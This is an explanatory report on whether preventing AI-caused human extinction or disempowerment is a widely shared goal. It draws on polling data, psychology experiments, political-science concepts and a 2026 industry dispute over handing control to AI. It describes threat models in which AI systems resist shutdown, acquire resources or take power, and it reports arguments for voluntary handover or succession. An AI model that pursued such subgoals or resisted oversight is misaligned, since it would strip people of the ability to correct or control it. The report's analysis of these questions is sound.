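# Whether society favours preventing AI-caused human extinction or disempowerment, and how the answer shapes policy debate

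## What the goal is and why people ask whether it is shared

Some AI researchers, and some heads of the companies that build AI, believe that future systems could cause human extinction or disempowerment, meaning the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, with or without deaths. People disagree sharply about how to deal with these dangers, and their proposals range from safety testing and mandatory standards to a slowdown, a pause or an outright ban. Much writing on AI policy treats this as a disagreement about method only. On this view, nearly everyone already wants to prevent these outcomes, so the debate should turn to how. In this report, "the goal" is preventing human extinction or disempowerment by AI, considered apart from any particular measure, and "the means" are the measures proposed for achieving it.

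Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, makes a cautious version of the claim in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that experts may differ on how probable the various outcomes are, but can generally agree that extinction would be catastrophic enough to "require special attention". The campaign group ControlAI goes directly from the warning to a ban. The home page of its *Superintelligent AI* campaign opens with top experts' warning of an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war, and the next line proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This step also assumes that people want the risk gone, that a ban would reduce it, and that the reduction would justify the ban's drawbacks.

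Whether people share the goal affects who has to prove what. If they do, a campaigner can fairly ask an opponent of the ban what they would do instead. If many people reject the goal, have never thought about it, or agree with it without giving it much weight, the campaigner still has to make most of the case.

The fear rests on an argument about what capable AI systems would do to complete ordinary tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, restated it in September 2026, the same month he addressed a briefing for US senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that the danger does not depend on a malicious user, because an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is an intermediate step towards some other end. For almost any task, a system does better if it stays switched on and has more computing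 power, money or energy, and people can prevent both. A sufficiently capable system that gives no weight to human welfare would then have a reason to kill people or take away their power to interfere. Disempowerment could also happen without an attack, if governments and firms handed over one decision after another until nobody could take them back.

Researchers who accept some form of this argument differ widely in how sure they are. Among the most confident is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on the problem. Its *The Problem* (2024) gives its scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI, if it comes this decade, will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within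 ten years at more than 10 percent. Franzen (2026) includes that estimate in a round-up of the warnings of September 2026 in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Another sceptical essay, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely, though "not an impossibility", and argues that public debate should concentrate on problems that already exist. Both pieces dispute the odds and the priorities but not the goal, so scepticism of this kind is not evidence against it.

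### The extinction statement

The best-known attempt to state the common ground is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It holds that reducing the danger of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with other threats to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time of release. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio; the chief executives of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; the US congressman Ted Lieu; and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for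 AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders were conspicuously absent.

The sentence states a goal but proposes no way to reach it, such as a law, a deadline, a testing regime or a pause. This fits its declared purpose, which was to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show experts how many of their colleagues took such risks seriously. A statement meant to attract many signatures has to leave out whatever would divide the signatories, and these signatories would have disagreed sharply about measures. MIRI cites the statement to support its argument that building smarter-than-human AI would end in disaster, yet Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it while running companies that were racing to build more capable systems.

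The statement is also an imperfect expression of the goal. The words "global priority" rank the problem, so a person could want very much to avoid extinction and still refuse to sign because they don't think AI belongs alongside nuclear war. The statement also covers only extinction. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, mentions "disempowerment", but he lists it among immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use, separately from the later threat to human existence. The signatures are therefore little evidence of whether the signatories would consider a permanent loss of human control, with everyone still alive, equally important. They also don't show what share of experts agree, since there is no record of who declined to sign. Pollsters have since asked the general public about the same sentence.

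### Shared ends, shared reasons

Political scientists distinguish position issues, on which voters want different things, from valence issues, on which they all want the same outcome and parties compete over who can deliver it. Donald Stokes introduced this distinction in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), a critique of the then dominant model, which assumed that voters want different things and pick the party nearest to them on a line from left to right. The economy is the usual example, and *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) uses it too. Every voter prefers a strong economy to a weak one, so the state of the economy is a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting them is a position issue. In these terms, the claim under test is that preventing AI-caused extinction or disempowerment is a valence issue, while a pause or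 a ban is a position issue.

Stokes called the classification of issues as valence or position issues "a matter to be settled empirically", in a passage quoted by De Sio and Franklin (2012) in *Strategic Incentives, Issue Proximity and Party Support in Europe*. De Sio and Franklin classify an issue by the share of survey respondents who agree with a statement about it. A share near 100 percent marks an ideal valence issue, and an even split marks an ideal position issue. From about 75 percent upwards, they expect some of the dynamics of valence competition to set in, although a real minority still disagrees. In their example, 92 percent of respondents in Slovenia supported redistributing income and wealth towards ordinary people, compared with 75 percent in France and Italy and 49 percent in Denmark, so the same proposal can be close to a valence issue in one country and divisive in another.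 A national total can also hide a split inside a party, and De Sio and Franklin expect a party with divided supporters to keep quiet about an issue however popular it is overall. Anyone who wants to call the goal a valence issue therefore needs figures by country and by party.

Support for preventing AI-caused human extinction or disempowerment will not be 100 percent, because some people object to the goal itself. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), has said that AI could displace humans and that "we should not resist succession". A handful of such objections would barely change De Sio and Franklin's measure.

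Evidence about the politics of AI in general is of limited help in judging whether people share the goal. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become strongly polarizing in advanced democracies, and look for the reasons in a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the same month, the essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) described AI as an "emerging wedge issue", which candidates can use to divide their opponents' voters. But the conflict in that essay is over regulation, which is a means, and voters could disagree about that even if nearly all of them wanted humanity to survive AI.

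People can also agree on an end for different reasons. A bishop may want humanity to survive because human life is sacred, and an atheist economist because of the welfare of future generations, and each may think the other's reason worthless. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people can accept a result, and perhaps a narrow explanation for it, without settling the fundamental principle behind it. Judges who hold rival theories of justice can decide a case together in this way.

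Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, which addresses the divide between people who work on present harms of AI, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about much more powerful future systems. They argue that the two camps can set aside their theoretical dispute when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, the camps could cooperate on rules for military AI and measures against AI-generated disinformation, which both have reason to want. As a precedent, they cite scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

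Sunstein's account does not fit this goal neatly. His participants agree on particulars, and when an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. With AI and extinction, people are supposed to share the abstraction but disagree about the specifics. Stix and Maas see this danger in their own proposal. They warn that a badly drafted agreement may settle on principles too vague to ground any action, and so give an appearance of consensus that hides the real disagreements. They also describe such agreements as brittle, because nobody has worked out where they would break down, and as a stopgap that can cut short a discussion worth having. So even if nearly everyone endorses the goal, a legislature may be no closer to passing a law.

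### Wanting, expecting, ranking and backing

Much confusion about public opinion on AI comes from conflating four attitudes. A person can want an outcome avoided, think it likely, rank it high among their concerns, and back a particular measure against it. They can hold any one of these attitudes without the others. For example, an invented respondent, Karin, a 58-year-old bus driver, answers a pollster as follows.

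| The pollster asks | This measures | Karin answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want to prevent AI from wiping out humanity or taking control of it for good? | Endorsement of the goal | Yes, obviously |
| How likely is that in the next fifty years? | Perceived likelihood | Perhaps one in a thousand |
| Which issues matter most to you? | Salience | Rent, and care for her mother; AI does not come up |
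| Should governments halt the development of more powerful AI? | Support for one of the means | No, though she would require safety tests |

A campaigner could correctly report Karin as a supporter of the goal, and an AI company could correctly report her as an opponent of a halt. It is an error to use one row of the table as evidence for another. For instance, the Center for AI Safety's press release cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, and presents this as public sentiment in line with the statement. But the poll measured belief in a danger, and Karin might well answer no to it even though she endorses the goal without hesitation.

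People can just as easily hold one of the views in the other rows without the rest. Sutton thinks displacement is a real possibility and does not want to resist it. Hubinger gives extinction a probability that most people would find horrifying, and works at a company that develops advanced AI. Bengio argues that the loss would be so great that it makes sense to spend effort on keeping its probability "infinitesimal", so somebody could think extinction very improbable and still want strong precautions.

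### Some survey vocabulary

Pollsters cannot interview a whole country, so they question a sample of people to represent it. How well the sample represents the country depends first on how pollsters recruit its members. For a probability panel, they select people at random, for example from a list of postal addresses, so everyone on the list has a known chance of being invited. For an opt-in panel, people sign up themselves, often online and for small payments. Opt-in panels are much cheaper and faster.

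No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose that 60 percent of adults have no university degree, but only 40 percent of the sample lack one. The pollster then multiplies each non-graduate's answer by 1.5 (60 divided by 40) and each graduate's answer by about 0.67 (40 divided by 60). If 90 percent of non-graduates and 70 percent of graduates endorse the goal, the raw result is 78 percent and the weighted result is 82 percent.

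The margin of error measures how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, it is usually calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, the range around the result would contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100. Quadrupling the sample size halves the margin. Subgroups have larger margins. For 250 supporters of one party, the margin is about 6 points, which matters when asking whether supporters of different parties share the goal. Weighting also widens the margin slightly. In the example above, 1,000 weighted answers carry about as much information as 857 unweighted ones.

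The formula assumes random selection, so it holds for an opt-in panel only if weighting has removed every relevant difference between people who joined and people who did not. Pollsters can weight by age, sex, education or past vote because they know how these are distributed in the population. They seldom have such data on how comfortable people are with technology. If panel members are more comfortable with computers than the general population, and this affects their view of AI, a larger sample from the same panel will have the same bias but a smaller reported margin of error.

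## Stating the goal precisely enough to test

Preventing "extinction or disempowerment" means preventing at least two outcomes, and some people would accept one to avoid the other. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay about the mood among AI developers in San Francisco, describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected humanity to end up under the permanent rule of an AI. He did not want that, but called it "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. If a pollster asked him whether he wanted to prevent extinction or disempowerment, he would probably say yes, and the pollster would not learn that he had resigned himself to disempowerment.

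### How bad extinction seems, and why

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out what people think is bad about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. It is harder to say which of the two steps down is larger. The first, from peace to 99 percent, causes 99 times as many deaths as the second. But only the second ends human history and prevents all the lives that would have followed. Parfit considered the second step larger, and predicted that most people would disagree.

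Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction on about 2,500 people, drawn from the British public, the US public and students at Oxford. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said it would. On scales from 1 to 7, the same people gave average ratings of 5.6 for how bad it would be and 6.0 for how strongly they felt it needed to be prevented.

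In their version of Parfit's comparison, Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 percent, to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the greater difference was between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or between 80 percent dead and everyone dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

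This choice depends on how many future lives extinction would prevent and how much those lives count. Let N be the number of people alive today and F the number of future lives that extinction would prevent, and suppose that humanity would fully recover from a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of people. If every life counts equally, that catastrophe loses 0.8N lives, and extinction loses a further 0.2N + F. The second loss is larger, which makes extinction uniquely bad, if F is greater than 0.6N. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 5 billion future lives, or fewer than forty years of births at the present rate. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he considers conservative, of at least 10^16 future lives. Anyone who accepts that figure and still disagrees with Parfit must value a future life at less than one two-millionth of a present one.

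Most people disagreed with Parfit. To find out why, the researchers gave some participants altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras, on the theory that people feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans. In another, the catastrophes sterilised 80 or 100 percent of people without killing anyone. A third kept the human deaths but reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from losing most of its members but not all of them. In the last, humanity would reach a utopia, a very long future without war, crime or depression, even if a catastrophe killed 80 percent of people. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

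| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopia if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Every altered version produced a statistically significant increase except the sterility version in the US sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences unless someone points them out. The evidence for the neglect is stronger than the evidence for the focus on deaths. The sterility version tests whether deaths distract people from the future better than the zebra version does, because its victims are still human, but it had a clear effect only in Britain. The zebra result could have another cause,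 since people are used to thinking of wild animals as species to conserve.

The utopia result also calls for caution. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) called the wording "a very strong manipulation" and doubted that a milder one would persuade as many people. The percentages also exclude everyone who gave an unexpected ranking. In the unaltered version, that was 17 percent of the British participants and 34 percent of the students. Schubert advises against reading much into such answers, which are common in online surveys. Some of these people were surely careless, but others may not think that extinction is the worst outcome.

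The researchers put the same questions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk (extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the unaltered version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad, although the question did not specify how good the future would be. So the public and the people who work hardest to prevent extinction share that goal, but largely for different reasons. Sunstein describes this kind of agreement among judges, and it has limits. Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, have reason to accept large sacrifices to avoid extinction in particular. Someone who mainly cares about the number of deaths has almost as much reason to prevent an AI disaster that kills 80 percent of humanity, and may wonder why campaigners single out the one that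 kills everybody.

The public's reasons are not fixed, however. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert suggests that people's views on this are unstable partly because most have hardly thought about the question. Later work by an overlapping team also suggests this, although it did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a list of possible reasons. Participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. The first two concern more than the immediate deaths. People evidently recognise long-term reasons on a list, but most do not use them unprompted when they compare catastrophes.

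Coleman and colleagues also let participants say that extinction within the next hundred years would be neither good nor bad. In two US samples, 69 and 66 percent called it bad, 7 percent in each called it good, and about a quarter chose the middle option. In a Chinese sample, 70 percent called it bad and 9 percent good. These samples were small (143 to 251 people), but they suggest that the 78 percent in the earlier study included some people who would have chosen a neutral option if offered one. On De Sio and Franklin's measure, two thirds would fall short of the 75 percent at which an issue begins to resemble a valence issue. But judging an outcome bad differs from wanting to prevent it, and these questions covered extinction from any cause. People might object more to a machine killing everyone than to humanity dying out from an unspecified cause. Coleman and colleagues' participants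 thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, though on average they considered both bad.

### What counts as disempowerment

Extinction is easier to define than disempowerment. The post *human empowerment in an ai society* applies "disempowerment" to several different situations. A few people may dominate everyone else, as in an authoritarian regime. A system may settle into a state that none of its members wanted, such as an endless arms race. Or human culture and ideas may stop shaping the future. A dictator with an army of obedient robots would disempower nearly everybody, yet a human would still be in control. Franzen, who is more afraid of people oppressing others with AI than of AI acting on its own, could therefore fear one kind of disempowerment but not another.

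In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the concept of gradual disempowerment, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts with the rapid seizures of power in earlier accounts. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces humans bit by bit in the roles that give them influence over the economy, the state and culture, until they have lost that influence and cannot get it back. The process might begin with companies replacing workers because AI is cheaper. As these companies grow richer, they can spend more on persuading governments and the public to permit further replacement. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits depends less on its citizens' work, and so has less reason to look after them. None of this requires an AI system to break laws or deceive anybody. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted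 technological progress. Someone who doubts that assumption can consider gradual disempowerment unlikely and still think it would be terrible.

A gradual and voluntary handover is harder to condemn than a seizure of control because it has no obvious perpetrator and no moment at which anyone takes anything. If humans end up healthy, rich and content, it also has no obvious victim. Its supporters often begin with self-driving cars, and argue that once statistics show these are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all. The same argument then applies to surgery, air traffic control, military defence and perhaps the national budget. At each stage, a critic has to explain why people should die to keep a human in charge.

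Critics can answer that agreeing to each step is different from agreeing to the result. A company whose competitors have all replaced their managers with AI may have to do the same or go bankrupt, so its agreement means little. Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Even a unanimous vote could not include people who have not been born, and a permanent handover would bind them too.

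Others doubt that a peaceful loss of human power would be bad if everyone's interests are considered impartially. They compare humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse lives as a result, and the agency of everyone else mattered too. If AI systems can have morally relevant interests, humans might likewise be a privileged class making room for others. But aristocrats who lost their privileges could still rely on courts and parliaments run by people much like themselves, whereas humans would depend on the goodwill of far more capable systems and have no way to enforce it.

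### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, the heads of AI companies quarrelled publicly over voluntary handover. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) described a view that had become common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

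Mills connected this view with remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that where lives and safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what the systems thought it made sense to reward in humans. Mills also noted that Amodei had said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

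Amodei's competitors had already begun distancing themselves from the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", but described his view of letting it complete a task, such as driving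 a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, as "mixed". He also accepted that there may have to be limits on how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

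Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for handover was "a reasonable inference from his writing". "Handoverism" here means the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. The remark about life-critical cases does not express that belief, since an AI can control air traffic without governing anybody. The passage about distributing resources comes closer, because deciding who gets what is a large part of government, but Amodei presented it as one possibility.

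The two sides' public statements are close. Earlier the same month, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither man defended letting AI govern, so the episode is poor evidence of an open split over the goal. But Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks leaves the difficult cases open, because gradual disempowerment happens through tasks. A parliament could keep all its formal powers while AI systems drafted the laws, forecast their effects, advised the voters and ran the ministries. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a future in which "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People could reach that position without ever agreeing to hand anything over.

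A better test of disempowerment may be whether people can take back a decision they have handed to AI, rather than whether that decision counts as governing. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can return to the old system if it dislikes the results. It has lost much more if no one remembers how the old system worked, or if the AI could prevent the switch back. For this goal, only a lasting loss of this kind counts as disempowerment.

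Some people openly defend handover. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI fully shared their values, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. She has estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, and Williams repeats the figure. But it is one essayist's impression, and she says she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing it. Williams also describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public.

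Many insiders seem to expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, speaks of a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will displace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Ball rejects the view, and argues that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than they have. He concedes that he could be wrong, for example if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by humans. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, but he states that the views are his own in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based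 on his lecture.

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that companies can build superintelligence and keep humans in control of it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that every alternative to handover he knows of is either at least as bad or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, anyone who sincerely wants humans to remain in control has to oppose building superintelligence, and the goal is less neutral between policies than it looks. OpenAI's leaders evidently believe that limits on superintelligence would be enough, so people can endorse the same words and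 still disagree about whether they rule out building it.

### Accepting AI as a successor

Handover at least leaves humans alive, but a smaller group of writers would accept AI replacing humanity altogether. Richard Sutton advises against resisting succession. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988), which makes succession seem natural, since parents do not usually hope to outlive their children. Ginevra Lily Davis goes further in "The Silicon Man", an essay that Teslo discusses. She proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and calls humans "a bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Elon Musk has used the same metaphor. Teslo writes that Musk seems to have made peace with the possibility of succession, though he has also backed technology to keep humans competitive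 by connecting their brains to machines.

Larry Page's charge of "speciesism" suggests the main philosophical argument for this view. If the worth of a mind depends on what it can think and feel, whatever it is made of, then a civilisation of wiser and happier machines could be at least as valuable as ours, and preferring humans would be a prejudice. An opponent can reply that nobody knows whether such machines would feel anything, and that if they did not, a civilisation of them would contain no one whose life went well. The opponent can add that even conscious, happy machines would not be entitled to replace anybody, just as a family that would enjoy a house more than its owners has no right to throw them out.

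Other people reject succession on religious grounds. In an interview that Mills cites, Maryland governor Wes Moore invoked the Book of Genesis and said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Teslo has little to say to people who welcome human extinction, and doubts that there are many of them.

The successor view also affects how one reads the experiments on extinction. In the utopia version of Parfit's comparison, participants were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Davis and Moravec hope that machines would carry these on. A longtermist who values the number of good future lives, and counts those of machines, might then regard replacement by AI as a smaller loss than extinction by an asteroid. The public's more common objection, that a great many people would die, applies equally to both. Though supposedly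 short-sighted, it is in this respect the stronger reason to oppose extinction by AI. It applies less well to a painless replacement, in which people had fewer and fewer children.

### Three ways to word the goal

The narrowest wording would be "preventing AI from killing all humans". Alexander and Teslo's acquaintance at the AI company could both accept it. Davis could reject it, as could anyone else who thinks the right successor would justify our disappearance. A few of the 7 to 9 percent who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good might also reject it. But the wording leaves out a disaster that kills 80 percent of humanity, which most participants in the Parfit experiments considered the larger part of the loss. It also leaves out any disempowerment that spares people's lives.

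A pollster could add seizures of power by asking about "preventing AI from killing humanity or taking control of it against people's will". This wording would put off anyone who trusts a benevolent AI more than existing governments and would not mind it taking over uninvited, but not supporters of a voluntary handover. Ball and Teslo, who fear that people will give up control one step at a time, could agree with the goal but object that it leaves out that danger.

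The broadest version is "ensuring that humanity keeps the ability to steer its own future". Only this wording covers disempowerment in full, including the voluntary kind. OpenAI and Amodei have both committed themselves to something close to it. Alexander could reject it, as could the Anthropic employees whom Mills's sources describe and those who see humanity as a new aristocracy. People who care about self-determination could also object on principle that if humanity freely decided to hand over control, forbidding this would restrict its power to choose its future. Defenders of the wording can answer that a person's freedom need not include the right to sell themselves into slavery, and that later generations would lose control through a decision they had not made. Most respondents who say yes will not have considered any of this. To find out whether they mean it, a pollster would have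 to ask whether they would still want humans in charge if AI made better decisions.

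## Asking the public whether they endorse the goal

The large American polls on AI seldom ask people simply whether they want to prevent AI from killing or disempowering humanity, perhaps because the answer seems too obvious to be worth paying for. They ask instead whether people agree with a statement, how concerned they are, how likely they think a disaster is, or how important it is that the government act. Anyone who wants to know how many people endorse the goal has to infer it from answers to these related questions.

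People who agree with the extinction statement very probably endorse the goal, but those who disagree may object only to ranking AI extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

When people are asked whether they are concerned, a yes is also stronger evidence that they endorse the goal than a no is that they reject it. Somebody who worries that AI could threaten human survival almost certainly wants humanity to survive. But somebody who considers the danger imaginary will say they are not concerned, even though they would be as horrified by extinction as anybody. The share of people who are concerned is therefore closer to a minimum for endorsement than to an estimate of it.

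Whether people think AI is likely to cause human extinction or disempowerment is a poor guide to whether they endorse preventing it, and the mismatch can go in either direction, as Karin the bus driver and Richard Sutton illustrate. These beliefs matter more to whether people support particular precautions, since someone who sees no danger has little reason to accept their burdens.

Answers to questions about the government's priorities may also reflect people's views about government. A libertarian, for example, may want humans to stay in control of AI but not trust any government to arrange it. Respondents can also call every item on a list important, so a high rating means more when the same people rate other items lower.

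### The extinction statement as a poll question

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put the extinction statement to Americans within days of its publication. It surveyed 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June through Prolific, an opt-in panel. The researchers used a more elaborate correction than ordinary weighting, first estimating how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then predicted the answers of people with each combination of these traits, such as Republican women over 65 in Ohio without a degree, and counted each prediction in proportion to the number of such people in the United States. This method compensates for having too few of these women in the sample, but, like weighting, it can't correct the results if the women who join Prolific are unrepresentative of their group.

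Each respondent answered two versions of the question, in random order. In one version, 59 percent agreed with the statement, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. In the other, 58 percent supported it, 22 percent opposed it and 18 percent were neutral. The wording hardly affected the share in favour, but some people who disagreed with the statement apparently did not oppose it. Adults under 25 were the least favourable, though the researchers estimated a majority in favour in every age group.

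A month later, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the same sentence for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 70 percent agreed. Two random samples of these sizes would rarely differ by 11 points by chance. Voters may be more worried than other adults, but the difference could also come from how the pollsters handled people without a view. If we leave out people who took neither side in the Rethink Priorities poll, agreement rises from 59 to 69 percent (59 divided by 85). Pollsters who push people to choose a side can therefore get a result like YouGov's even if opinions are the same.

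Harvard undergraduates were much less supportive. In a 2024 survey of 273 of them, which Kestin and Soares also cite, only about 40 percent agreed with the statement. Their age may explain part of the gap, since the youngest adults were also the least supportive in the national poll. But most adults under 25 in that poll still supported the statement, so something about Harvard students, or about which of them answered, must explain the rest. Evidently, a group can be highly educated and hear a good deal about AI without accepting the ranking.

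In March 2026, Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Soares, the president of MIRI, asked people whether they agreed with the same sentence at a public event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 93 percent agreed beforehand and 96 percent afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. Kestin and Soares write that the gap between their audience and the 70 percent of voters who agreed may partly reflect who attended, but is also consistent with growing concern as AI has advanced. Who attended is enough to explain the gap, since people who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to take the subject seriously. The result therefore can't replace a new national poll. The national figures for the sentence date from the summer of 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release.

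Both national results fall short of the 75 percent at which De Sio and Franklin expect an issue to start behaving like a valence issue. This would be evidence against a shared goal if the sentence stated only the goal. But the sentence also ranks the goal, so respondents could share the goal and still reject the sentence.

### Putting a number on the danger

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, the median 15 percent, and the most common about 1 percent. Five people answering 1, 1, 15, 40 and 73 percent would produce the same three figures. A newspaper could accurately report either that Americans on average see about a one-in-four chance of extinction or that their most common answer is about one in a hundred.

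The format of the answer matters even more. In a survey that April, Rethink Priorities had offered descriptions instead of numbers, and an estimated 66 percent of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when the answer was a number, an estimated 13 percent of adults put the probability at exactly zero, and about half put it at 15 percent or more. If opinions hadn't changed, at least 16 percent of adults would have described a chance of 15 percent or more as "not at all likely". The questions were not identical, and the statement had come out between the surveys, but neither difference seems large enough to explain this. Many people probably have no settled probability in mind and come up with one only when a survey requires it.

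Later polls returned to verbal scales. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025. Of those surveyed, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. At least 10 percent of respondents therefore thought a loss of control was likely but destruction was not. The question about control is the closest of these to a question about disempowerment, though an AI that humans could not control would not necessarily govern them.

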